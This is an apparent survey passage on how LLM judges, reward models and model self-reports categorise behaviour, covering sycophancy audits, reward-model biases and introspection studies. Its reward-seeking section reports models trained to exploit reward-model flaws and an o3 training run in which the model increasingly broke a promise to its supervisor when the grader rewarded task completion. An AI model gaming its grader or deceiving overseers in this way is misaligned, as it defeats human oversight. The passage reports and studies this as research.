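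Pan and colleagues first tested whether judges would follow an explicit rule for such conflicts. They told the judges which answer was better on each criterion and instructed them to name no winner if each answer was better on at least one. They also told the judges not to choose the answer that won on more criteria. Six open models with no reasoning step still named winners in 9 to 81% of 1,345 conflicts.

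Some of these choices depended on which answer came first. In 577 cases, a model chose the same answer in both orders, and that answer always won on more criteria. The models had applied the majority rule, which the instructions prohibited, instead of the stated rule. With reasoning turned on, three models broke the stated rule only twice in 9,720 judgments.

Reasoning can't supply a preference that the overseer never stated. When given an explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol named no winner in any of 400 conflicts. When the rubric didn't specify how to make the trade-offs, it named a winner in 176 conflicts, and in 119 of those it didn't say what extra preference it had used. The output format also changed between the two tests, so the missing rule may not account for the whole difference.

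An explicit rule also doesn't ensure that the judge applies each criterion as people do. Pan and colleagues selected 23 pairs of responses where four human raters agreed that each response was better on at least one criterion. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid trials. In every trial, it applied the rule correctly to its own scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, but those scores differed from the raters'.

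People also read such criteria differently. When the researchers applied the same rule to a person's own criterion scores, the result contradicted that person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average scores of the other three raters instead, the figure was 28.8%. A judge may therefore differ from one person's idea of "helpful" no more than another person would.

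### Sycophancy in responses that count as refusals

A single overall label can hide a problem that the judge's detailed scores reveal. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited eight Gemini models by having a judge rate 8,830 responses from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal. The audit also labelled each response "challenged" or "agreed" overall, depending on whether the refusal scores showed that the model had declined the request.

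One user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and asked the model to call it a breakthrough. The model called the user a visionary and compared them to Leonardo da Vinci. The response received the maximum sycophancy score, but its verdict was "challenged". In all, 1,658 responses, 19% of the total, had a "challenged" verdict despite sycophancy scores of 3 or more.

The verdict explained 29% of the variance in the sycophancy scores. Keough found that no other cut-off or formula based on the refusal score could explain more than 35%, so most of the unexplained variance comes from measuring refusal instead of sycophancy. A request for praise usually contains nothing harmful to refuse. In a sample scored by four judges, 52% of votes on prompts seeking approval of lifestyle choices came with a written reason that nothing harmful had been requested, compared with only 0.2% of votes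 on unethical proposals.

Even the sycophancy score may combine behaviors that the model encodes separately. Some of Keough's prompts invite agreement with faulty reasoning, while others ask for praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the models they studied, which did not include Keough's, encode these two kinds of sycophancy separately. Keough's category averages preserve some of this difference. Without added safety instructions, the models scored 2.29 on prompts with faulty logic and 3.27 on demands for praise.

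The sycophancy scores need independent confirmation because the main judge was one of the Gemini models under study, and the five human raters included the author and three family members. These weaknesses affect the scores more than the point about the verdict, which follows from how the verdict is defined.

### Human questionnaires for models

A personality questionnaire also applies categories that someone chose in advance. Psychologists derived many of these categories through factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. If people who call themselves talkative also say they enjoy parties, both questions can contribute to an extraversion score. A language model's extraversion score is hard to interpret unless the model's answers are related in a similar way.

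Several studies found that language models' answers to personality tests do not have the same structure as people's answers. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the relations between questions and factors differed substantially between people and models. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) found a plausible structure in human answers to the HEXACO personality test, but no sensible structure in answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

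*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) reports more favourable results. In flagship models, scores from a new factor analysis correlated strongly with the standard scores for the Big Five personality traits. But the researchers didn't consider factor analysis a suitable main test, because the variation came from their prompts and was not random enough to stand in for differences between individuals.

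The usual measure of similarity can also make a poor match look good. Tucker's coefficient compares the strength of each question's relation to a factor in people, x, and in models, y:

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

Suppose the values for three questions are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in people, but 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in a model. Although the order is reversed, the similarity measure φ is about 0.90, above the conventional threshold of 0.85 for an identical structure. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) corrected for this by shuffling the questions. On one questionnaire, φ was within the range expected by chance for 10 of 37 models simulating survey respondents.

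Different human trait names can also refer to much the same property when applied to models. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that one component explained 47.1% of the variance in the scores. Models at one end of this component were more willing to say that they had feelings and bodily experiences, and less inclined to give socially desirable answers. Two models could therefore get different empathy scores mainly because one was more willing to describe itself as having an inner life. This interpretation is partial, since ratings of the questions' content explained only 22% of the variation in how closely each question was related to the component.

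### Categories built from models' own answers

Other researchers build categories from what models write instead of using human ones. ValueLex, an early project of this kind, produced the dimensions of competence, character and integrity, which *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025) presents as a value system specific to language models. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a larger vocabulary of 123 values. In selected types of real conversation, every conversation involved at least six of these values, while the ten human values in Schwartz's standard system covered 93% of the conversations.

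A list of 123 values will cover more than a list of ten. The average exchange matched 47.6 of the 123, which suggests many of the labels overlap or apply broadly. Coverage also doesn't show that a model treats these values as separate.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested such categories against behaviour. The study's questionnaire had 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Answers from 25 models produced five stable factors, none of which corresponded to a Big Five trait: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

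Human raters then scored samples of the models' responses for the same five qualities. Their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the questionnaire scores, although human and LLM ratings correlated at 0.51. A stable category in a model's answers about itself may therefore be a poor predictor of its behaviour. For responsiveness, questionnaire scores correlated much more strongly with LLM judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18), so checking the questionnaire only against LLM judges would have made a researcher too confident in it.

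Even a perfect questionnaire of this kind would describe only how models differ from one another. If all 25 models distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones equally well, their scores wouldn't vary on that ability, and factor analysis wouldn't find it.

### Comparing a rubric with the judged model

Most of these experiments show that a judge or questionnaire fails to measure the concept people intended. Few test whether the model under evaluation makes a distinction that the rubric leaves out. For example, Chen and colleagues used another language model to edit the sentences, so their results don't show what "may" means when a subject model uses it.

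Existing work suggests the comparison is possible. Chen and colleagues cite a study that found a direction for expressed uncertainty in a model's activations and used it to change how uncertain the model sounded. But the models that can represent hedging may not be the ones whose hedges a judge has overlooked.

Researchers could test this directly with a subject model that writes "may improve" in some answers and "improves" in others. They would first check whether the choice is related to something in the model, such as how often it gives the same answer when asked again. They could then change the activations associated with uncertainty and see whether the model's wording and later decisions change as expected. If they do, that would be evidence that the model distinguishes between the two phrases and uses that distinction.

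They would then give the judge pairs of the model's answers that differed only in this respect, and pairs that differed only in style. Repeating each judgment would help distinguish consistent failures from random variation. If the judge gave "may improve" and "improves" the same verdict, it would miss a distinction that the subject model had made.

The researchers would also need to run the judge with a rubric that mentions certainty. If that fixed the problem, the original rubric had left the distinction out. If the word "may" still didn't affect the judgment, the problem would be how the judge interprets the rubric. Human annotators could show whether people notice the same difference, but the study shouldn't drop pairs when they don't, because that would exclude any distinction that the model makes and people don't.

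## What reward models reward, compared with the qualities they are said to measure

A judge at least receives its concept in words. A reward model receives only comparisons, and people supply the words for its output afterwards.

### One number and the words for it

A reward model usually consists of a language model with one extra layer. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, give the standard form. The language model turns a prompt x and a response y into a list of numbers z, and the extra layer takes a weighted sum:

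r(x, y) = w·z

As described earlier, the Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that people prefer response A to response B at σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)). Training adjusts the weights w and the language model to reduce the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response people preferred and y⁻ is the other one. Concept probes learn from the same kind of loss.

The word "helpfulness" comes from the annotators' instructions or from the developers, and nothing in these formulas refers to that quality. Developers may use the word even when they know that it fits badly. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) introduces the score as a number that "reflects the helpfulness" of a response, then explains that reward models often score long responses highly whether or not they help.

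A reward model can be either the model being described or the overseer's tool, and a mismatch can occur in both roles. When someone calls its score "helpfulness", that word may not fit what the reward model responds to. Developers also use the score to train other models, and it may not reflect a distinction that the trained model makes.

### Length and thoroughness

Suppose a reward model uses only two properties of a response, length and thoroughness. In every training pair, the preferred response is both longer and more thorough, and by the same amount d. Its lead is then

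w₁d + w₂d = (w₁ + w₂)d

where w₁ is the weight on length and w₂ the weight on thoroughness. Only the sum of the weights matters, so all weights that add up to 1 fit the training data equally well. They differ on a new answer that is one unit longer than its rival but one unit less thorough.

| Weights (length, thoroughness) | Lead in a training pair with d = 1 | Lead of the new answer | Predicted chance that it wins |
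|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | +1 | 73% |
| (0, 1) | +1 | −1 | 27% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | +1 | 0 | 50% |

More training pairs of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between these reward models, so the choice has to depend on something other than the preferences. For instance, many developers penalise the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for each of the first two rows and 0.5 for the last. Training with that penalty would produce equal weights, although no annotator expressed a view on how to trade length against thoroughness.

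In a real reward model, the outcome also depends on the base language model, which supplies the initial properties in z. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models' values vary systematically with the base model. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models, controlling for the source and quantity of preference data.

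### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary, roughly 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, as the answer. Most studies of reward models instead begin with a suspected bias, such as length, and measure its effect.

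Two reward models from the same developer ranked tokens quite differently. The first ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top and gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence. The second gave high scores to "freedom" and "opportunity", and most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness influenced the first model more strongly, while training for helpfulness had more influence on the second.

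The human ranking used for comparison came from a website where more than 12,000 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things with Wikipedia pages. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. Ignoring ties, two models therefore agreed on about 78% of pairs on average, and a model agreed with people on about 65%.

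Visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. "Black people" was about 200th for visitors and 6,591st for the models. Christian and colleagues think words for identity groups may get low scores because they often appear in the rejected responses of safety training data. If so, the models have learned to penalise words that accompany harmful content, much as a model could learn to reward length.

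The 0.29 is hard to interpret because the visitors saw pictures, answered a different question ("Which do you rank higher?"), and weren't a representative sample. The disagreement between models is more informative, since they all scored the same answers to the same prompt. It shows that reward models with similar purposes and good benchmark results are not interchangeable. But one-word answers are unlike most responses that reward models score in training, and the models may agree more closely on more typical responses.

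The models also tended to give common words higher scores. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the effect remained statistically significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest" prompt and in eight for the prompt asking for the worst thing ever. A word's frequency has no obvious connection with helpfulness, so this tendency may also come from the base model.

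### Descriptions learned from preference data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for patterns in the comparisons themselves. They represented each response as a list of numbers, subtracted one list from the other in each pair, and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the differences. The SAE had only 32 features, with about four active for each pair. As in the SAE labelling covered earlier, a language model then described each feature. The researchers kept the descriptions that predicted the feature's activity on new pairs.

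Across seven datasets, a simple model using these features predicted people's choices with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.766 for a reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on the full text. By their calculation, the features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, so a short list of readable differences accounts for much of what can be learned from the preference data. The rest could come from finer details of wording or from qualities that the features cannot represent. Accuracy is probably one such quality, because the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly on the grounds that their text representations were unlikely to reveal whether an answer was right.

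Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can *measure* from those it *expresses*. If both responses in every pair are equally religious, the dataset can't measure whether people prefer religious answers. When responses do differ in some property, the labels may express a preference for or against it, and which one can depend on the dataset. On LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, going along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered it by 14 points. A reward model trained on both datasets would get conflicting signals about refusals, but developers might still call its score "helpfulness".

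The Community Alignment dataset contains a real case like the example of length and thoroughness. Responses that emphasised sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 points lower, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could learn to penalise either irrelevance or sustainability, and the two penalties would give different scores to an answer about reducing a household's emissions.

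These descriptions concern the data, and a reward model might have learned something else from it. To test this for refusals, the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), with no clear loss on other questions. The original labels on those pairs had therefore helped teach the reward model to prefer unsafe answers.

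*UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method of searching for shortcuts in text classifiers, reports similar patterns in RewardBench 2 itself. Without being given a list of suspected shortcuts, the search found that length, formatting and refusals predicted the preferred response. In one part of the benchmark, nine of the ten strongest predictors were features of the text's structure rather than its words. The search examined only the benchmark's labels and didn't test any reward model.

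### Attributes named in advance

Other researchers start with the overseer's own list of qualities. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF. Given only the text, none reached an AUROC of 0.74. Adding the response's length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal raised the best AUROC to 0.84.

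This is higher than the 0.672 that Movva and colleagues got from learned features, but the two can't be compared directly because Oprea and Bâra's models still had the full text and the studies used different data. The gain shows that named attributes can help predict preferences, but not that they describe an ordinary reward model, which has no separate input for length. Even in the augmented models, the weight on length may not equal length's total effect, because the text part of the model can also respond to length.

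Rewriting responses is a better way to find out what affects an existing reward model's scores. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) took pairs of responses and named behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. They added each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. An explanation passed if adding the behaviour raised the reward and removing it lowered the reward.

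The table compares an earlier method that uses a fixed list of attributes, free descriptions by GPT-4o, and three language models trained on the results of such rewrites. It gives the share of explanations that passed for each of three reward models.

| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o | Trained explainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1% | 35.6% | 44.4–48.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 23.1% | 35.0% | 38.0–41.4% |
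| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 42.9–45.3% |

Specific descriptions therefore did better than attributes chosen in advance, and feedback from the reward model helped further. Even with the best explainer, though, more than half of the explanations failed. Some failures may come from the rewriting, since adding a behaviour to a finished response can lower its score by making it clumsy.

Explanations from the fixed list predicted the reward model's choice 72 to 74% of the time, not far below GPT-4o's 75 to 79%, although far fewer of them passed the rewriting test. An explanation can predict a choice by naming something that accompanies the real cause. An overseer who checked only the predictions would have underestimated the difference between the two methods.

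Developers can also build a reward model from separate parts that are easier to inspect. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) computes the reward from SAE features and uses GPT-4o to name them. One feature's description refers to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. Duan and colleagues use a few learned factors that can only add to the score. Both designs make it easier to see which parts produced a score, but someone still has to work out what each part responds to, and the names can fail in the same ways as other feature labels.

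Reward models that write a critique before choosing a response can choose correctly even when the critique is flawed. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared such critiques with people's. Among the models tested, the rate of correct choices with flawed critiques was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller model, RM-R1 7B. In one example, a model rated two answers about the French Revolution as factually correct and chose the better organised one. The human critic chose the same answer because the other one contained historical errors.

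"Flawed" here means that the critique didn't resemble the human one closely enough, so some of these critiques may give a sound reason that the human critic left out. A match with the human critique also doesn't prove that the stated reason produced the choice. To test that, researchers would have to correct the historical errors and see whether the preference changed.

### Two reasons for the same response

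This evidence concerns what reward models respond to, not whether they can detect distinctions made by the model they train. Their ability to do so is limited because the score, r(x, y), depends only on the prompt x and the response y. If a model could write the same response either to help the user or to please the grader, it would receive the same reward in both cases, so the reward gives training no basis for favoring one motive over the other.

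A model's goal matters when different goals would lead to different responses later. A model whose goal is to help would admit that it couldn't finish a task, but one whose goal is a high score might hide the failure if it predicted that the grader would miss it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, gave models beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the models then behaved accordingly. The version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in the NLA audit described earlier was similarly trained on documents about supposed flaws in reward models. A model can therefore learn what a reward model favours and act on it. If the reward model really has the flaw, it will give a high score to a response that exploits the flaw.

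### Separating the grader from the user

Højmark and colleagues tested whether models distinguish what their grader rewards from what users or developers want. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer double ones. The other learned the reverse. A shorter account of the study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the grader gap, which in this case is

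gap = rate(grader: single, users: double) − rate(grader: double, users: single)

where each rate is the share of programs written with single quotation marks. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap that it sides with users. The opposing preferences are necessary because, in early trials, models that learned only one party's preference sometimes assumed that the others shared it.

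The researchers checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please the grader, users or the developer. On short programming tasks, the gaps always favoured the party each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the gaps for the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training of that version.

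They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during the run. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the other way around. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

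| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

At the late stage, the model broke its promise most often when it had learned that its developers objected to broken promises. In one transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, it recalled that leadership treats broken commitments as failures, reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and broke the promise. This is good behavioural evidence that the model distinguishes what the grader rewards from what its developers want.

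Some evidence also comes from activations. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which linear probes showed that the model represented training tasks differently depending on how easy they were to exploit. The difference grew during training. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, which suggests that the model was using this representation to earn reward.

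There is still very little direct evidence that a reward model misses a distinction made by the model it trains. Marks and colleagues and Højmark and colleagues both planted the beliefs they tested, and the trend during training comes from a single run of one family of models. The grader in the o3 documents was an automated code checker, not a reward model trained on human preferences. Because a reward model's score, r(x, y), depends only on the prompt and the response, it can't separate the two motives when they produce identical responses. Neither study measured how often this happens in ordinary training with a reward model, so the practical size of the problem is unknown.

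Højmark and colleagues also chose the categories "grader", "user" and "developer". They expect a capable model to represent these roles because each has a clear place in the model's situation, and they regard their results as some evidence for this. But they acknowledge that if their documents severely mismatch the model's own concepts, the resulting changes in behaviour could be only noise. They also acknowledge that more reinforcement learning might give models concepts that such documents can't express. For example, a model might distinguish tasks that someone will check from tasks that no one will, regardless of who does the checking. The documents never contrast those two kinds of task, so the grader gap could not separate that distinction from loyalty to the grader.

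## Comparisons of a model's self-descriptions with an outsider's

An overseer who doubts an outside tool's categories could ask the subject model to describe itself. This helps only if the model's account contains something an outsider couldn't have worked out. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) state this idea in testable form as the *privileged access hypothesis*. It predicts that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than a different model trained to explain those same computations.

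### The same evidence for two models

Researchers train a model on evidence about itself, train a second model, the outsider, on the same evidence, and compare their answers on new cases. If the first model does better, it may have information the outsider lacks, or it may simply be better at the task. Using a more capable outsider helps rule out the second explanation. Swapping the roles also helps, because a model that is merely better at the task should win in both roles.

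The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an influential experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model did so more accurately than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) notes that this advantage appeared mostly in simple settings and didn't consistently carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

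### Explaining features, patches and hints

Li and colleagues extended the design from a model's outputs to its internal computations, using three kinds of explanation.

- **Feature descriptions.** The explainer receives a direction from the subject's activations in place of a word, and describes the inputs that activate it.
- **Activation patching.** Researchers run the subject on "Paris is the capital of" and replace some activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the answer changes, and to what.
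- **Input ablation.** The subject answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint. The explainer predicts the answer without the hint.

The main subject for feature descriptions was Llama-3.1-8B. In the table, the label score is an LLM judge's rating of how closely each description matched an existing label. The activation score is a simulation score for descriptions of whole activations, which the explainers had not trained on. Both scores are scaled to 100. Similarity compares the explainer's activations with the subject's on the same text.

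| Explainer | Similarity | Label score | Activation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the subject) | identical at the start | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained conversion | 21% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random conversion | not given | 63.9 | 12.6 |

The 70-billion-parameter model did worse than the subject's own copy despite being far more capable, so a lack of capability doesn't explain the gap. Llama-3-8B, a separate model whose activations are very similar to the subject's, did as well as the copy. The advantage therefore extends to any model with activations like the subject's.

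The two rows for the larger model suggest that much of its difficulty was in reading the subject's activations. Its own activations contain more numbers than the subject's, so it needs a matrix to convert the subject's activations into its format. Starting from a random matrix, it scored 12.6 on whole activations. When Li and colleagues first trained the matrix to map the subject's activations onto the larger model's activations for the same text, the score rose to 33.8. Qwen's similarity of 0.1% could also reflect a mismatch in format, because two networks can hold the same information along different directions.

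The describing model's skill still matters. When Gemma-2-9B was the subject, a copy of the same model had a label score of 43, while the instruction-tuned version of Gemma scored 57 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.

On patching and hints, the researchers swapped the roles of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of explanations that were exactly right.

| Subject | Task | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
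|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Patching | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Llama | Patching | 48.6 | 41.7 |
| Qwen | Hint removal | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Llama | Hint removal | 63.8 | 56.7 |

Each model explained itself better than the other model could explain it, which a general difference in skill can't account for. However, self-explainers trained without the patched activation still scored 59.9 for Qwen and 45.2 for Llama, keeping more than half of their lead over an outsider that had it, so their lead on patching doesn't depend mainly on reading the activation. A self-explainer starts with the subject's weights, so it can process the sentence much as the subject would and reach the same answer. This is a real advantage, but it comes more from repeating the subject's computation than from observing it.

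### Explanations that help someone else predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations that models give without special training. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would say about a patient who differs in one or two respects. As in Denamganaï's near-miss test, the gain is a proportional reduction in errors, here the predictor's errors with the explanation compared to without it. If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, errors fall from 20% to 14%, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

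The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. Gains fell in all five families, from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5, even when the replacement came from a stronger model. Some of the difference may come from private reasoning that a model writes before its explanation. But the Gemma models don't reason privately first, and their own explanations still had a smaller, statistically significant advantage.

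The outsiders' explanations supplied about 88 to 95% of the gain, so most of what helped the predictor was not specific to the model. The outsiders also had a harder task than in the two-model design, because they explained their own answers and had no training on the subject's behaviour. If two doctors reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, each doctor's explanation will help more in predicting that doctor's next diagnosis. But a colleague who had studied the first doctor's past cases might explain that doctor's diagnoses just as well.

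### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

Training a model to explain itself also changes its behaviour, which can make the training labels out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, used this to test whether a model learns to describe itself or only to imitate its labels. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while penalising changes in that behaviour:

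L = E[−log p(e | q)] + λ · E[KL(p₀ ‖ p)]

The first term rewards the model for giving the labelled explanation e for a question q. The second penalizes changes in its answer probabilities, p, from their original values, p₀, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

Some of the model's behaviour changed anyway. Every label described the old behaviour, but where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, explanations fitted the original behaviour better. Guo and colleagues think the labels have to stay close to what the model currently does, but one of their tests, which varied the learning rate, suggests that this isn't the full explanation.

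The effect persisted even with labels taken from Llama, which agreed with Qwen's labels on only 53% of examples. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

In another test, the researchers taught Qwen to answer nonsense questions without giving it explanations of the answers. It then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from such questions 90.5% of the time. A version trained on explanations but not on the nonsense questions predicted this model's behaviour no better than chance. The first model's explanations must therefore have been based partly on what it had learned to do, not only on the explanation labels.

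Patching supports the same conclusion, since activations that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its explanation. The correlation between the two effects across positions in the network was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The answer and explanation seem to share much of their computation, at least for the hint questions in this test.

### Outsiders that do just as well

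Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no self-advantage with the same pair of model families. They looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made that mistake in one of 30.

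Each experiment of this kind gives a yes-or-no question about whether a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 such questions about themselves, and trained each on the same number about the other. On new questions about each model, the outsider did as well as the model itself. Claude Opus 4.8, without this training, did about as well as the trained models or slightly better.

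Access to the subject's activations didn't help outsiders here either. With Gemma-3-27B as the subject, Opus had an AUROC of 0.814 from the conversation alone and 0.808 to 0.812 with an activation oracle, an NLA or SAE features.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own rates of behaviours such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Even when a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with its measured rates. The correlation was 0.28 when the model was asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of itself. It was 0.35 when the researchers used the average of other models' predictions about themselves, although averaging removes some noise and so favours the outsiders. Each model's predictions fitted its own behaviour barely better than they fitted other models' behaviour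 (0.27 compared with 0.25).

When models had only a description of the situation, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour that were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

An earlier dispute concerned *temperature* (T), a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The network gives each possible token i a score sᵢ, and software chooses a token with probability proportional to exp(sᵢ/T). If the only two possible tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the likelier one has a probability of 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) showed that a Gemini model could report its temperature correctly after some prompts, and counted this as a "lightweight" form of introspection.

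Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, objected that an outsider could do the same. In their tests, models judged their own temperature no better than chance and no better than they judged another model's. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that the reports depended on style, so a model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was.

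### Why the results disagree

Some of the tasks give the model little information that an outsider lacks. For example, the software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the network can only infer the temperature from the words chosen. A model could in principle do this better than an outsider by using the probabilities it had assigned to those words, but the models that Song and colleagues tested apparently didn't.

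The hint and patching tasks are more favourable to the subject, because the question contains the complete input and the subject could usually produce the right answer by processing that input again. A rate describes behaviour across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single computation represents such a tendency, whereas a property of one response exists in the computation that produces it. The questions about edited prompts fall between these cases, because each concerns one conversation but the correct answer depends on how often a behaviour appears in 10 or 30 free-text responses.

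This can't be the whole explanation, because Binder and colleagues also found no advantage in a hint test, using GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Karvonen and colleagues say the effect may be fragile. They also suggest that a model must learn the subject's general tendencies before private information can help, which would take more examples for varied conversations than for one type of hint. Training the same pair on narrow and varied questions, with increasing amounts of data, would test this.

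Agreement between models can also hide a self-advantage. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 80% of questions. An outsider that perfectly predicted its own success could reuse those predictions for the subject and be correct 80% of the time, without knowing anything about the subject. A subject that predicted its own success with 80% accuracy would then appear to have no advantage, even though the outsider's predictions would be wrong on every question that only one of the models gets right.

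Ashuach and colleagues tested this with probes that predicted whether a subject model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. Across all questions, the subject's own activations usually gave no clear advantage. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, they gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions but none for mathematics. Selecting these questions puts probes that use the other model's activations at a disadvantage, because signs that the other model will be right now indicate that the subject will be wrong. But the same selection produced no advantage in mathematics, so it probably doesn't explain all of the factual result. A plausible reason for the difference is that each model remembers different facts.

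Shared behaviour is less likely to explain why models predict their own rates poorly. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that differences specific to each model made up only about 4% of the measurable variation in test-taking ability, but as much as 97% in some tasks where models act as agents. Even where their behaviour differed greatly, models showed no dependable advantage in predicting their own. For now, the evidence fits Barez and colleagues' view that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

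### From a self-advantage to a concept

Even if the subject reliably described itself better than an outsider did, this wouldn't show that it has concepts its overseer lacks. An outsider could share all of the subject's concepts and still fail because it couldn't read the subject's activations. On feature descriptions, Llama-3-8B did as well as a copy of the subject, and a trained conversion considerably improved a much larger model's results.

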